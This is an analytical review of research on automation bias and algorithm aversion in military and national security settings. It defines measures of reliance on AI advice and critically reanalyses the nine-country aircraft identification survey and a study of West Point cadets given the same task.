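# Automation Bias and Deference to AI Among National Security Decision-Makers

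## Over-reliance and under-reliance on AI advice: definitions and measures

A defence official has followed a neighbouring state's troop movements for a month and puts the chance of an attack at 20%. An AI system that processes many of the same intercepts, satellite images and field reports puts it at 60%. The official has an hour to settle on a final estimate before she briefs a minister, and she cannot check how the system reached its figure in that time. She can keep her original estimate, adopt the system's or choose a number in between.

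This kind of software is a decision-support system, which supplies information or recommendations that a human may accept or reject. Armed forces already use such systems in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, lists Ukraine's Delta and GisArta, which pool battlefield sensor data; Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generate targeting recommendations in Gaza; and the American Maven system, which US Central Command reportedly used in the 2026 war against Iran. Military policy generally keeps a person responsible for the decision. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) argues that this arrangement gives a false sense of security, because the main risks come from how people use the machine and sometimes rely on it too much.

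### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) give a civilian example that did not involve AI in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's output despite substantial evidence against it, even though it was unlikely that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves.

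Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice from a machine, as when an operator fires on a friendly aircraft that the software has labelled hostile. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when a duty officer sees missile launchers leaving their garrison in a photograph but does nothing.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of algorithmic advice that one would do better to follow. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines both terms relative to the algorithm's reliability, so neither heavy use of a very reliable system nor neglect of a poor one counts as bias.

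When a system's recommendation on a yes-or-no question differs from the person's first answer, four outcomes are possible. The labels below follow the West Point study's coding.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias (an error of commission) |
| **The person rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

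Deference means moving one's judgment towards the machine's, whether or not the machine is right. It covers both cells in the top row but is an error in only one. Sometimes people are trained to defer. Kahn describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle needed to clear the deck and manual correction makes a crash more likely. A study that reports only how often people defer therefore does not show that they made a mistake.

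### Calibrated reliance

The table sorts decisions by whether the advice proved right in hindsight, so an official who rejects correct advice for good reasons is in the same cell as one who rejects it out of pique. Many researchers build on this kind of sorting to set the standard that people should follow an AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that this standard does not separate what a person believes about the AI's general accuracy from how well the person judges the case at hand.

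Suppose an official answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time and an AI system does so 80% of the time. Their mistakes are independent, and nothing about a particular question indicates which of them is right. Over 100 questions they will disagree on about 44, with the AI right on 32 and the official right on 12. Her best policy is to follow the AI on all 44, which gives her 80 correct answers instead of 60. Under the table's definitions, 12 of those cases would still count as automation bias. If she followed the AI less often to avoid them, she would make more mistakes overall.

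Guo and colleagues set the benchmark differently. They define a person's reliance level as a conditional probability:

reliance level = Pr(the person chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the person's own)

The appropriate level of reliance is how much a rational decision-maker with the same information and payoffs would rely on the advice. Relying on it more than that is over-reliance, and relying on it less is under-reliance. In the calculation above, the appropriate level is 100%. Calibrated reliance similarly means following advice to the degree justified by its accuracy relative to one's own.

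An official can follow an AI at the right overall rate but in the wrong cases. Two officials may each follow it in half of their disagreements with it, but one does so on vehicle counts, where the system is strong, and the other on political intentions, where it is weak. Guo and colleagues separate "reliance loss", the loss from following too often or too seldom, from "discrimination loss", the loss from following on the wrong occasions. They measure both in lost payoff because a large departure from the ideal level of reliance can be harmless. For example, if the human and the AI are equally uninformative, every level of reliance does equally badly.

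Telling good advice from bad seems to be the harder part. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was accurate on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials, 20.8% when its advice was correct and 9.7% when it was wrong. Given the AI's accuracy, these figures imply that people rejected about 28% of the good advice and 39% of the bad, so they could tell the two apart a little. Depending on how much detail and explanation the interface gave, between 61.8% and 66.9% of decisions counted as appropriate reliance, whereas always following the AI would have scored 75%. The interfaces that gave more detail and explanation did better only because people followed the advice more often. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, the same shift would have made decisions worse.

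### Switching rate

Most experiments use a two-step procedure, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant gives an answer, sees the advice, and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance on AI and found that 20 used some version of this procedure.

The switching rate is the share of trials in which a person changes an initial answer after seeing advice. It suits tasks with a few fixed answers, such as friend or foe. Studies calculate it with different denominators, so comparing raw rates between experiments is risky. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) divides the number of switches by the number of trials on which person and machine at first disagreed, while the West Point study's main measure counts any change of answer across all trials with advice. If an adviser disagrees with a participant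 on 40 of 100 trials and she switches only on 20 of those, her rate is 50% by the first method and 20% by the second.

A switching rate also doesn't measure whether people were right to switch. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes a lie-detection task with AI advisers of low, medium and high quality. Participants who knew nothing about the adviser's quality switched equally often for all three. Once they had that information, they switched less for the two weaker advisers and about as often as before for the best one. The switching rate of uninformed participants alone would not have shown that they were treating a poor adviser like a good one.

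Splitting the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer by whether that answer was right separates over-reliance from under-reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at trials where the person initially disagreed with the AI. It measures over-reliance as the share of wrong recommendations to which the person switched, and under-reliance as the share of correct recommendations to which the person did not switch. The initial disagreement matters because a participant who was already right before receiving correct advice did not need the advice to reach the correct answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that measures that ignore the first answer count such cases as appropriate reliance.

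Even the split rate does not show why people reject advice. The West Point study codes every refusal of correct advice as algorithm aversion, but Kahn and colleagues concede that some refusals may reflect confidence in one's first answer rather than distrust of the algorithm. This seriously limits what can be inferred from the label.

### Weight of advice

For a numerical estimate, a plain record of switching throws away most of the information, since it treats a move from 20% to 21% like a move from 20% to 60%. Researchers use the weight of advice instead:

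weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it outright. If the official who began at 20% sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50%, she has moved three quarters of the way to the AI's estimate, so her weight is (50 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 30/40 = 0.75.

Whether a weight of 0.75 on the AI's advice is too high depends first on how accurate the AI is compared with the official. If both give unbiased estimates with independent errors, the best weight on the advice is the official's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. Equally accurate estimates should each get a weight of 0.5. If the official's estimates of an enemy's missile stocks typically miss by 20 and the AI's by 10, the variances are 400 and 100, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is 400 / (400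 + 100), or 0.8.

How much weight the AI's advice deserves also depends on how far the two judgments rest on the same evidence. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) notes that averaging improves accuracy less as estimates become less independent. An adversary's deception could mislead both the official and the AI if they drew on the same intercepts. If their evidence is wholly separate, the official can be justified in moving past the AI's estimate. Suppose both started from a base rate of 10% and then found entirely different indications of an attack, which raised the official's estimate to 20% and the AI's to 60%. Bayes' rule combines these into a probability of about 77%, which amounts to a weight of 1.4 on the AI's advice. These calculations require an estimate of each party's accuracy, which is easy to obtain for aircraft identification and very hard to obtain for predictions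 of war.

People tend to give advice from other people less weight than these benchmarks. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that respondents weighted their own opinion more heavily than the adviser's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, give 0.2 to 0.3 as a common range for the average weight given to advice.

Averages of this kind can mislead because a mean of 0.5 could describe a group in which everyone went halfway, or one in which half the members adopted the advice and the rest dismissed it. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. The distinction matters to a government because one official who fully adopts a false estimate may do more harm than ten who each shift slightly. The formula can also give small shifts a high score when the advice is close to the initial estimate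 (an official at 58% who moves one point towards an AI's 60% scores 0.5), and it is undefined when the two are equal. Like the switching rate, it measures movement, so researchers need to check separately whether the movement improved the estimate.

### Stated trust

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire, as opposed to the reliance researchers observe in a task. Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish trust from confidence. They tie trust to knowledge of a particular actor or shared experience with it, while confidence can rest on test results and institutional standards that a person has not examined personally. An officer might have confidence in a system because it passed its trials and still not trust it. Self-confidence, her belief in her own ability at the task, is a separate variable.

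These attitudes predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated with following its recommendations at r = 0.425, accounting for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed them. One partial explanation, which Raees and Papangelis mention, is that a person may think little of a system and still have to use it. A survey in which officers express caution about AI is therefore better evidence of their attitudes than of how they would act with twelve minutes to respond to a warning on the screen.

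### What "experience" can mean

When people expect experienced decision-makers to handle AI advice better, as they often do, they may mean experience with AI, skill at the task or seniority. A person can have one of these without the others. A general with thirty years' service may never have used an AI system and may not have interpreted a satellite image since she was a captain, while her youngest analyst may do both every day but have no authority to act on the results.

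Horowitz and Kahn measure experience with AI using an index called AI background, which combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and direct experience of using it. The West Point version is based on two quiz questions, whether respondents had heard or read about AI, and their programming experience, use of AI applications and technical degrees. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people with the least background would be averse to AI, those with a little would over-rely on it because they knew enough to feel competent but too little to see the limits, and those with a great deal would be close to calibrated. The index measures acquaintance with AI in general, so someone can score high without having used the system giving the advice or seen it fail.

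Skill at the task changes how much a person should defer to AI advice. The better a person is at identifying aircraft, the less she should defer to a given machine, so a skilled operator who discounts its advice may be perfectly calibrated. In Yaniv's 2004 study, *Receiving other people's advice*, more knowledgeable respondents discounted advice more. The aircraft experiments estimate skill from accuracy in five practice rounds. Self-confidence is a poor substitute for that score because people can be confident and wrong.

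Senior officials are responsible for the outcome, and the raw data usually reaches them through staff. Neither the AI background index nor a practice score measures seniority. If senior officers deferred less than junior ones, the cause might be their rank, age, skill or unfamiliarity with AI, and researchers would have to measure these separately to identify the cause. The general literature offers little help because the participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed were lay users or crowd workers.

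## The nine-country aircraft identification experiment

Horowitz and Kahn also recruited members of the public, but they gave them a military task and asked in detail about their familiarity with AI. In 2022, they surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. Horowitz and Kahn chose countries that had published a national AI strategy and that differed in region, political system and AI investment. They registered their hypotheses in advance, released a preprint in 2023 and published the study in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. The detailed figures are in the preprint, and its main claims also appear in the journal abstract.

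### The task and the advice

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. In five practice rounds, participants saw the whole aircraft, had no time limit and learned after each answer whether it was right. In the ten test rounds that followed, five easier and then five harder, they had a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds, and features were partly or wholly hidden.

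After each first answer, a "team member" offered its own identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The experiment randomly varied whether this adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or was "still undergoing testing", and whether its answer was right or wrong. For example, a participant in Sweden might see a jet with its tail partly hidden, pick "enemy", and then read that an algorithm still in testing had identified it as friendly. In a control condition, participants learned that the team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

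The questions about AI came after the tenth round. Participants' reported trust in AI may therefore partly reflect the advice they had just received.

### What the switching rate counts

Participants changed their answer on 23% of the trials with advice, which understates how often they deferred when the advice contradicted them. The advice was right at random about half the time, so it contradicted the first answer on about half of those trials, regardless of the participant's accuracy. If nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, participants switched in about 46% of disagreements.

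Random advice also makes it hard to say how much switching was too much. An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice provides no information, so nobody who could beat a coin toss had anything to gain by following it. But participants didn't know the advice was random. They had little information about the adviser besides its description, and "extensive testing" is a decent reason to follow one. Much of the switching was therefore sensible given what participants had been told, even though almost all of it was over-reliance given the adviser's real accuracy.

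Kahn and colleagues later separated right from wrong advice to tell good changes from bad ones. They used only the easier rounds with AI advice and included 702 of the participants, all aged 25 or under with some university education. These participants followed wrong advice in 9.0% of 1,592 trials and failed to follow right advice in 45.1%, which looks like far more aversion than automation bias.

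The second figure, 45.1%, is probably inflated. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the first answer. But 702 people would produce only about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9), and about half of those would involve a contradiction. The figure therefore seems to include people whose first answer was right and who kept it when the AI agreed. Their regression on wrong advice alone, which also includes the cadets they studied, is easier to interpret. In that regression, members of the public had an 18.2% chance of following wrong AI advice.

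### The inverted U

Horowitz and Kahn's main result concerns AI background, their index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. They estimated how likely participants were to change their answer in response to AI advice at each level of the index and of its three components, holding other characteristics at their averages.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
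| AI background (whole index) | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

They see the pattern they expected in these curves, with aversion at the bottom of the index, automation bias in the middle and more balanced use at the top. The switching rates alone can't support this reading, because predicted switching is lower at the top of the index than at the bottom. If little switching meant aversion, the people who knew AI best would be the most averse.

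Evidence of balance has to come from the quality of the changes, and an appendix to the preprint provides some. It classifies each change participants made because of AI advice as helpful (from wrong to right) or harmful (from right to wrong). Among participants who got fewer than three practice rounds right, the helpful share rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. With random advice and participants close to guessing, indiscriminate switching would make about 50% of changes helpful. So people with more AI background seem to be better at telling good advice from bad, at least among those who did badly in practice. This is more relevant to calibrated reliance than the inverted U is, although the measure leaves out good advice that people rejected.

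The shape of the curve is also less certain than the table suggests. The regression behind its first row includes the index, *b*, and its square:

log-odds of switching = 1.289*b* − 1.547*b*² + other terms

This expression peaks at *b* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Only a quarter of participants scored above roughly 0.31, so in the fitted model, more AI background goes with more deference for more than three quarters of them. The raw averages peak at a much lower score, near the mean of 0.22. Someone with a score of 0.35 should defer more than the average participant according to the model, but less according to the raw data.

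The predicted fall to 16% is an extrapolation, because the coefficients give that figure only at a score of 1 and the highest score in the preprint's summary statistics is 0.86. At 0.86 the same equation gives about 19%, almost the same as at the start of the curve. A safer reading of the model is that deference rises by about five percentage points and then returns to roughly its starting level, though few people had scores high enough to confirm the return.

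Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI correctly, so Horowitz and Kahn gave knowledge a weight of one fifth in the index and familiarity and experience two fifths each. Someone who had heard about AI from several sources, done some programming and recognised which applications use AI could therefore score as high as 0.8 without answering either knowledge question correctly, so the people at the upper end of the index are not a sample of AI experts. The regression also uses only 26,214 of the 39,903 trials with AI advice, probably because many participants gave no usable answer about their politics or their attitude to AI. If the people who answered "don't know" were mostly those who knew least about AI, there is little data at the lower end of the curve as well.

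### The Dunning-Kruger interpretation

Horowitz and Kahn call the pattern a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little competence overestimate their ability. Here, the overconfident people would be those in the middle of the index.

The experiment did not test that mechanism. Testing it would require comparing how well participants thought they understood AI with how well they actually did, and the index does not measure how well they thought they understood it. The account also requires confidence in one's understanding of AI to raise deference while confidence in one's own ability to identify aircraft lowers it. Both effects are possible. But the experiment did not assign participants their AI background, and people who have read a lot about AI differ from people who haven't in other ways, only some of which the regression takes into account.

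Research on consumers conflicts with the claim that people with the least background are the most averse to AI. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in cross-country data and six further studies that people who understood AI less were typically more open to it. The paper attributes this openness to a sense that AI is magical, which knowledge dispels. In these results, openness falls as understanding grows, rather than rising first and then falling.

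The components of the index may explain some of the conflict. Switching varied most with familiarity, which measures whether people had heard or read about AI, and rose ten points there. With knowledge, it rose three points and then fell nine, which is closer to what Tully and colleagues found. Hearing about AI and understanding it may have opposite effects on deference, and an index that adds them together would then show deference rising and later falling. This is only a conjecture, because the falling part of the knowledge curve depends on those few high scorers. Receptivity to a consumer product also differs from changing an answer.

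The survey also dates from 2022. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that exposure to AI has spread since then, although they expect the average person is still at an early stage of knowledge. A familiarity score that was high in 2022 may be ordinary now, so placing today's officials on the 2022 curve would be risky.

### Practice scores and self-confidence

Participants who got no practice rounds right later changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. In the regressions, each additional correct practice round lowered switching by 1.1 percentage points when the adviser was an algorithm and by 0.8 points when it was human.

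Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, since participants had just seen how well they were doing. It might equally reflect skill, which would justify deferring less. The spread of the scores favours self-confidence. Someone who guessed in all five rounds would get 2.5 right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.12. The participants got 2.65 right, with a standard deviation of 1.21. Much of the difference between a participant who got one right and a participant who got four right was therefore luck. If the two then treated advice differently, the feedback is a likelier cause than their ability. (Inattention could produce a similar pattern, if careless people both scored badly and changed their answers carelessly.)

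On this reading, a few lucky calls early on may be enough to make someone less willing to accept a machine's advice, so the result doesn't show that competent people know when to trust themselves.

Another set of experiments found no significant link between people's accuracy at a task and how much they relied on an algorithm. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) asked about 1,500 people in three online experiments to estimate how many people were in a photograph. They then showed participants an estimate that supposedly came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people.

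### Difficulty, testing and trust in AI

Participants switched more in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points when an algorithm advised them and 4.1 when a human did. Because the harder rounds always came last, tiredness or a growing habit of consulting the adviser may explain part of the increase. Bogert and colleagues found a similar effect of difficulty, slightly stronger for algorithmic advice than for the crowd's. The aircraft experiment did not find a stronger effect for algorithmic advice.

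More switching in the harder rounds may not reflect more automation bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that these rounds hid one feature entirely, so participants couldn't verify the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a system without consulting readily available evidence against it, from a strong form, in which they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. A participant who can't see the tail has no such evidence to consult, and accepting the advice of a tested system may be her best option.

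The same difficulty affects other laboratory studies. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants separated enemies from civilians with a robot's advice. According to UC Merced's news report on the work, *Study*, participants first saw pictures marked as ally or enemy, then classified one from memory, without its mark, before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot then agreed or disagreed, and they had two chances to change their minds. They too could check the advice only against a fading memory.

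Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised switching by 1.7 points for the algorithm and 1.6 for the human analyst. But participants followed a tested human more than a tested algorithm, and an untested algorithm more than an untested human. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the public holds people and machines to different standards, and that even a half-finished algorithm may seem preferable to an analyst prone to human error. The wording could also explain the difference, because an analyst who is "being trained" is a novice, whereas people are used to software that its makers are still testing.

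The label mattered most to people who had done well in practice. Those with the best practice scores switched about 20% of the time for a tested algorithm and 16% for an untested one, while those with low scores treated the two alike. For a tested human, the switching rate was around 24% at every practice score. Doing well in practice seems to have made people more selective about algorithms but no less willing to listen to a qualified colleague.

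All these effects are small. Difficulty, the label, the practice score, age, sex, education and country together account for about 1.5% of the variation in switching answers in response to AI advice. Among the 702 young participants whom Kahn and colleagues re-examined, the label made almost no difference.

The evidence on general trust in AI is less clear. Horowitz and Kahn measured it with seven statements. About 46% of participants agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, and 43% that it is dangerous. People with below-average trust paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been tested, while those with above-average trust switched considerably more when it had. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a favourable view of AI makes people more willing to follow it. But the coefficient on sentiment towards AI is negative in all four regressions that also include AI background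 or one of its components, and significant at the 5% level in one of them. The relationship is therefore not simple, unless the variable is coded in the opposite direction from its name.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025) gives stronger evidence that attitudes matter, because it separates good suggestions from bad. Its 2,784 participants reviewed AI-generated suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Sceptics caught more of the AI's errors than people who favoured automation did. Neither a bonus payment nor the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made a meaningful difference.

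### Whether the public can stand in for officials

Horowitz and Kahn give two reasons for using the public to study national security decisions. They cite research, including Philip Tetlock's work on expert political judgment, that found little difference in quality between experts' decisions and ordinary people's. They also argue that a sample without specialist training makes countries easier to compare, since prior training might bias the results. Political scientists have also used survey experiments on the public to study the democratic peace and the political costs of backing down from a threat. Horowitz and Kahn still recommend that future studies test elites and people who work in national security.

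Similar quality of judgment does not show that officials and the public rely on AI to the same degree, since two groups can be right equally often even if only one of them follows the AI's advice. Officials may be no better than the public at predicting a war and still be much more confident in their predictions, and in this experiment people with more reason for self-confidence deferred less to the AI.

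The argument from training supports comparisons between countries but weakens comparisons with officials, who differ from the participants partly because of their training. The participants did barely better than chance even with a full view of the aircraft and unlimited time. An air force would not assign people with such poor accuracy to identify aircraft, and people who can barely do a task have unusually little to lose by taking advice.

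Some results should transfer better than others. The finding that a "tested" label increases deference comes from random assignment, and it would hold for officers as long as the label affected them in the same direction. The inverted U comes from comparing different people, so its shape could change in a group whose members all have military training. The rates, such as the 25% at the peak, depend on this task and this mix of advice, so they are a poor guide to how often a minister would defer.

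*Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, found the opposite of automation bias among 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, but less when the system explained its output. Their reluctance may come from military experience, the gravity of the decision, or both, since approving a strike that could kill civilians is much more serious than identifying an aircraft in a picture. To separate the effect of experience from that of the task, researchers have to give soldiers the same aircraft to identify, as Kahn and colleagues did with cadets at West Point.

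## West Point cadets given the same aircraft task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to cadets at West Point. They recruited from an international relations course required for every cadet, so the pool included both future engineers and English majors. The course director emailed 529 cadets and offered bonus points worth 0.1% of the course total, and 236 completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues call the respondents a representative cross-section of the academy, but this is less certain than it would be for the whole course, because only 45% of the cadets chose to answer.

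The comparison group was the 702 young participants in the 2022 public survey, who came from nine countries. The average age was about 22 in both groups. Women made up 28% of the cadets and 57% of the comparison group.

### Why military training might raise or lower automation bias

Kahn and colleagues saw reasons to expect either result. An officer who fears that the enemy will decide faster may leave more of the decision to software, even if she knows it makes mistakes. If she is acutely aware of her own limits in battle, she may overestimate a machine that is supposed to be more accurate. She may also lack the technical training to see where it is likely to fail.

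On the other hand, cadets learn about military technology and its responsible use whatever their major. They expect to use such systems when lives depend on the result, so they have a strong motive to learn the systems' limits. The academy also teaches all cadets the basics of AI, and its theme for the academic year of the survey was "The Human and the Machine."

Kahn and colleagues made a firmer prediction about algorithm aversion. They expected cadets to reject correct AI advice less often than the public would, whichever account of automation bias was right. Cadets who trusted AI too much would have little reason to reject its advice, and well-calibrated cadets would use the system as intended.

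### How often cadets followed wrong advice

The cadets made fewer errors of commission than the public sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, they switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 20 times in 516 (3.9%), compared with 143 times in 1,592 (9.0%) for the public. Kahn and colleagues estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, using a regression that adjusted for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice scores, age and sex.

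| Measure | Cadets | Public sample | Rounds in the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice, adjusted | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% | 45.1% | Easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Changed answer, summary tables | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
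| Changed answer, main text | 6.5% | 11.6% | Not explained |

The adjusted percentages are about twice the raw ones, mainly because the raw figures count every round, including the roughly half in which the advice was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. Without those rounds, about 258 would remain for the cadets and 796 for the public, and the raw error rates would be 7.8% and 18.0%. The statistical adjustments themselves therefore changed very little.

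Even the narrower denominator seems too broad. The regression covers 870 rounds, which is too many unless it includes rounds in which the person's first answer was already wrong and the AI agreed, leaving no right answer to give up. The paper doesn't report how accurate first answers were in the test rounds, but in the practice rounds the cadets got 77% right and the public sample 52%. If both groups were as accurate in the test rounds, which were easier, the cadets started with the right answer and then got wrong AI advice about 199 times, and gave up the right answer in 10% of those cases. The public sample was in that position about 414 times and gave up the right answer in 35%.

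Those two percentages are estimates from the published totals, not findings of the paper, and the time limit may have made both groups less accurate. But if the cadets were still more accurate than the other group, the published rates understate how much better they were at keeping a correct answer.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the cadets' result rests on only 20 errors. A simple comparison of the raw rates gives p < 0.001, but it assumes that every round is independent, and one careless cadet could account for several errors. The regression allows for this and gives p ≈ 0.01. It estimates that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 39% of the public's (95% confidence interval about 19% to 81%). A real difference is likely, but it could be much smaller or larger than the headline figure of one half.

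### Whether cadets rejected correct advice as often

The two groups had almost identical rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4% and 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues count this as evidence against their prediction. They conclude that whatever made the cadets less prone to automation bias did not make them more willing to accept correct advice, and that armed forces may have to address the two problems separately.

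But the cadets' aversion figure has the same problem as the public's. It almost certainly includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, because the paper counts 516 of the easier rounds and the AI should have contradicted the cadets' first answers in only about 260 of them.

The AI's advice was right in about 258 of the 516 rounds, and the paper codes 229 of these (89%) as algorithm aversion. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 89% of the rounds in which the AI was right, yet they got only 23% of the practice rounds wrong. In most of the 229, the cadet probably identified the aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer. This too is an inference from the published totals, because the paper doesn't say how it coded rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

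If the inference is right, the match between the groups means very little. With half the advice correct, the aversion rate can't go much above 50%, and it falls below that only when people switch from a wrong answer to a right one. Any group that seldom switches will score in the mid-forties, whether its members distrust AI or got the answer right the first time. The same weakness affects the paper's claim that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice.

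The published totals can't show the true rate of aversion either. They imply that cadets switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one about 29 times, but this figure assumes that exactly half the advice was right. Chance variation in that share could easily change the figure by 10 or 20 in either direction. Kahn and colleagues recorded every first answer, so they could calculate the rate from only the rounds in which a cadet began with the wrong answer and the AI offered the right one.

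Even without these numbers, it is clear that automation bias and algorithm aversion need not move together. A cadet who ignores the AI altogether has no automation bias, but she also rejects all its good advice. If she instead checks the wing tips and tail against the guide whenever the AI disagrees with her, and switches only when the AI turns out to be right, she makes both errors less often. A commander who knows only that a unit now accepts fewer wrong recommendations can't tell whether its members are checking the AI's advice or ignoring it.

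### Tested and untested advisers

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%). They changed them about as often for an algorithm (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). In the public sample, neither the testing (11.7% against 11.4%) nor the type of adviser (12.1% against 11.1%) made a significant difference.

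Kahn and colleagues connect the cadets' response to West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", meaning that a person's expectations of a system match its accuracy. Paying attention to test results is part of that. But the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so the cadets had no chance to show that their confidence matched the adviser's accuracy. They did show that they took the description seriously, which is sensible when the description is honest, but a contractor's exaggerated claims about testing might have influenced them just as much.

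These switching rates all come from the paper's main text, which gives averages of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public. The summary tables give 14% and 23% for what appears to be the same measure, and Kahn and colleagues don't explain the difference. Including the control rounds, in which nobody could switch, would lower the public's 23% only to about 20%. Excluding the harder rounds wouldn't halve it either, judging by the small effect of difficulty in the full 2022 survey. The main text may count only switches after wrong advice but divide them by all rounds with advice, which would roughly halve both figures, but this is a guess. Cadets switched about 40% less often than the public in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups holds, but the rates themselves are not reliable measures of how much cadets defer.

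The cadets were indifferent to the type of adviser, but participants in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study of a replica targeting system, were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author who discusses the study in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, warns that it is a single study with clear limitations. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Israeli participants faced a graver decision than the cadets and used a different kind of system.

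### Whether training explains the difference

The experiment compared cadets with civilians and did not train anyone. The two groups differed in several ways besides training that could have produced the same result, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that training was the cause. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) nonetheless presents the result as evidence that training works.

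AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, although people with more of it should have made fewer errors if the training worked by teaching cadets about AI. Its regression coefficient was 0.069 (standard error 0.116), which is close to zero and slightly in the direction of more errors. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the AI background index, against 0.25 for the public sample, and 33 of the 236 cadets answered both knowledge questions correctly. General attitudes to AI did not predict the error either, though cadets were more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than people.

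This null result isn't conclusive, because the regression assumes that each extra point of AI background has the same effect. It could miss a curved relationship like the one Horowitz and Kahn reported for the public. Kahn and colleagues left out the squared term that would have detected it.

The curve doesn't explain the cadets' advantage, though. Kahn and colleagues say that the cadets' higher scores place them further along it, towards calibrated use, but deference in the 2022 regression peaked at a score of about 0.42. The West Point study weights the parts of the index differently, but the cadets still score about 0.39 under the 2022 weights, close to the peak. The 2022 model therefore predicts that cadets would switch slightly more than young civilians, who score about 0.25 on either weighting, but the cadets switched much less.

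Skill at the task is a more likely explanation. The cadets did much better than the public sample during practice, so they had more reason to keep their answers when an algorithm contradicted them. Skill could also explain why they responded to information about the adviser's testing, since the best performers in the 2022 survey did the same without any West Point training.

The regression adjusts for practice scores and finds that they have no significant effect, but this doesn't rule out a role for skill. Five two-choice questions are a crude test of ability, so adjusting for the score removes only part of the real skill difference between the groups, and the rest remains in the estimated West Point effect. Skill also affects the outcome in two opposing ways. A skilled cadet starts with the right answer more often and so has more chances to be persuaded to change it, but she is also harder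 to persuade. These effects could cancel out, leaving a coefficient near zero even if skill mattered a great deal.

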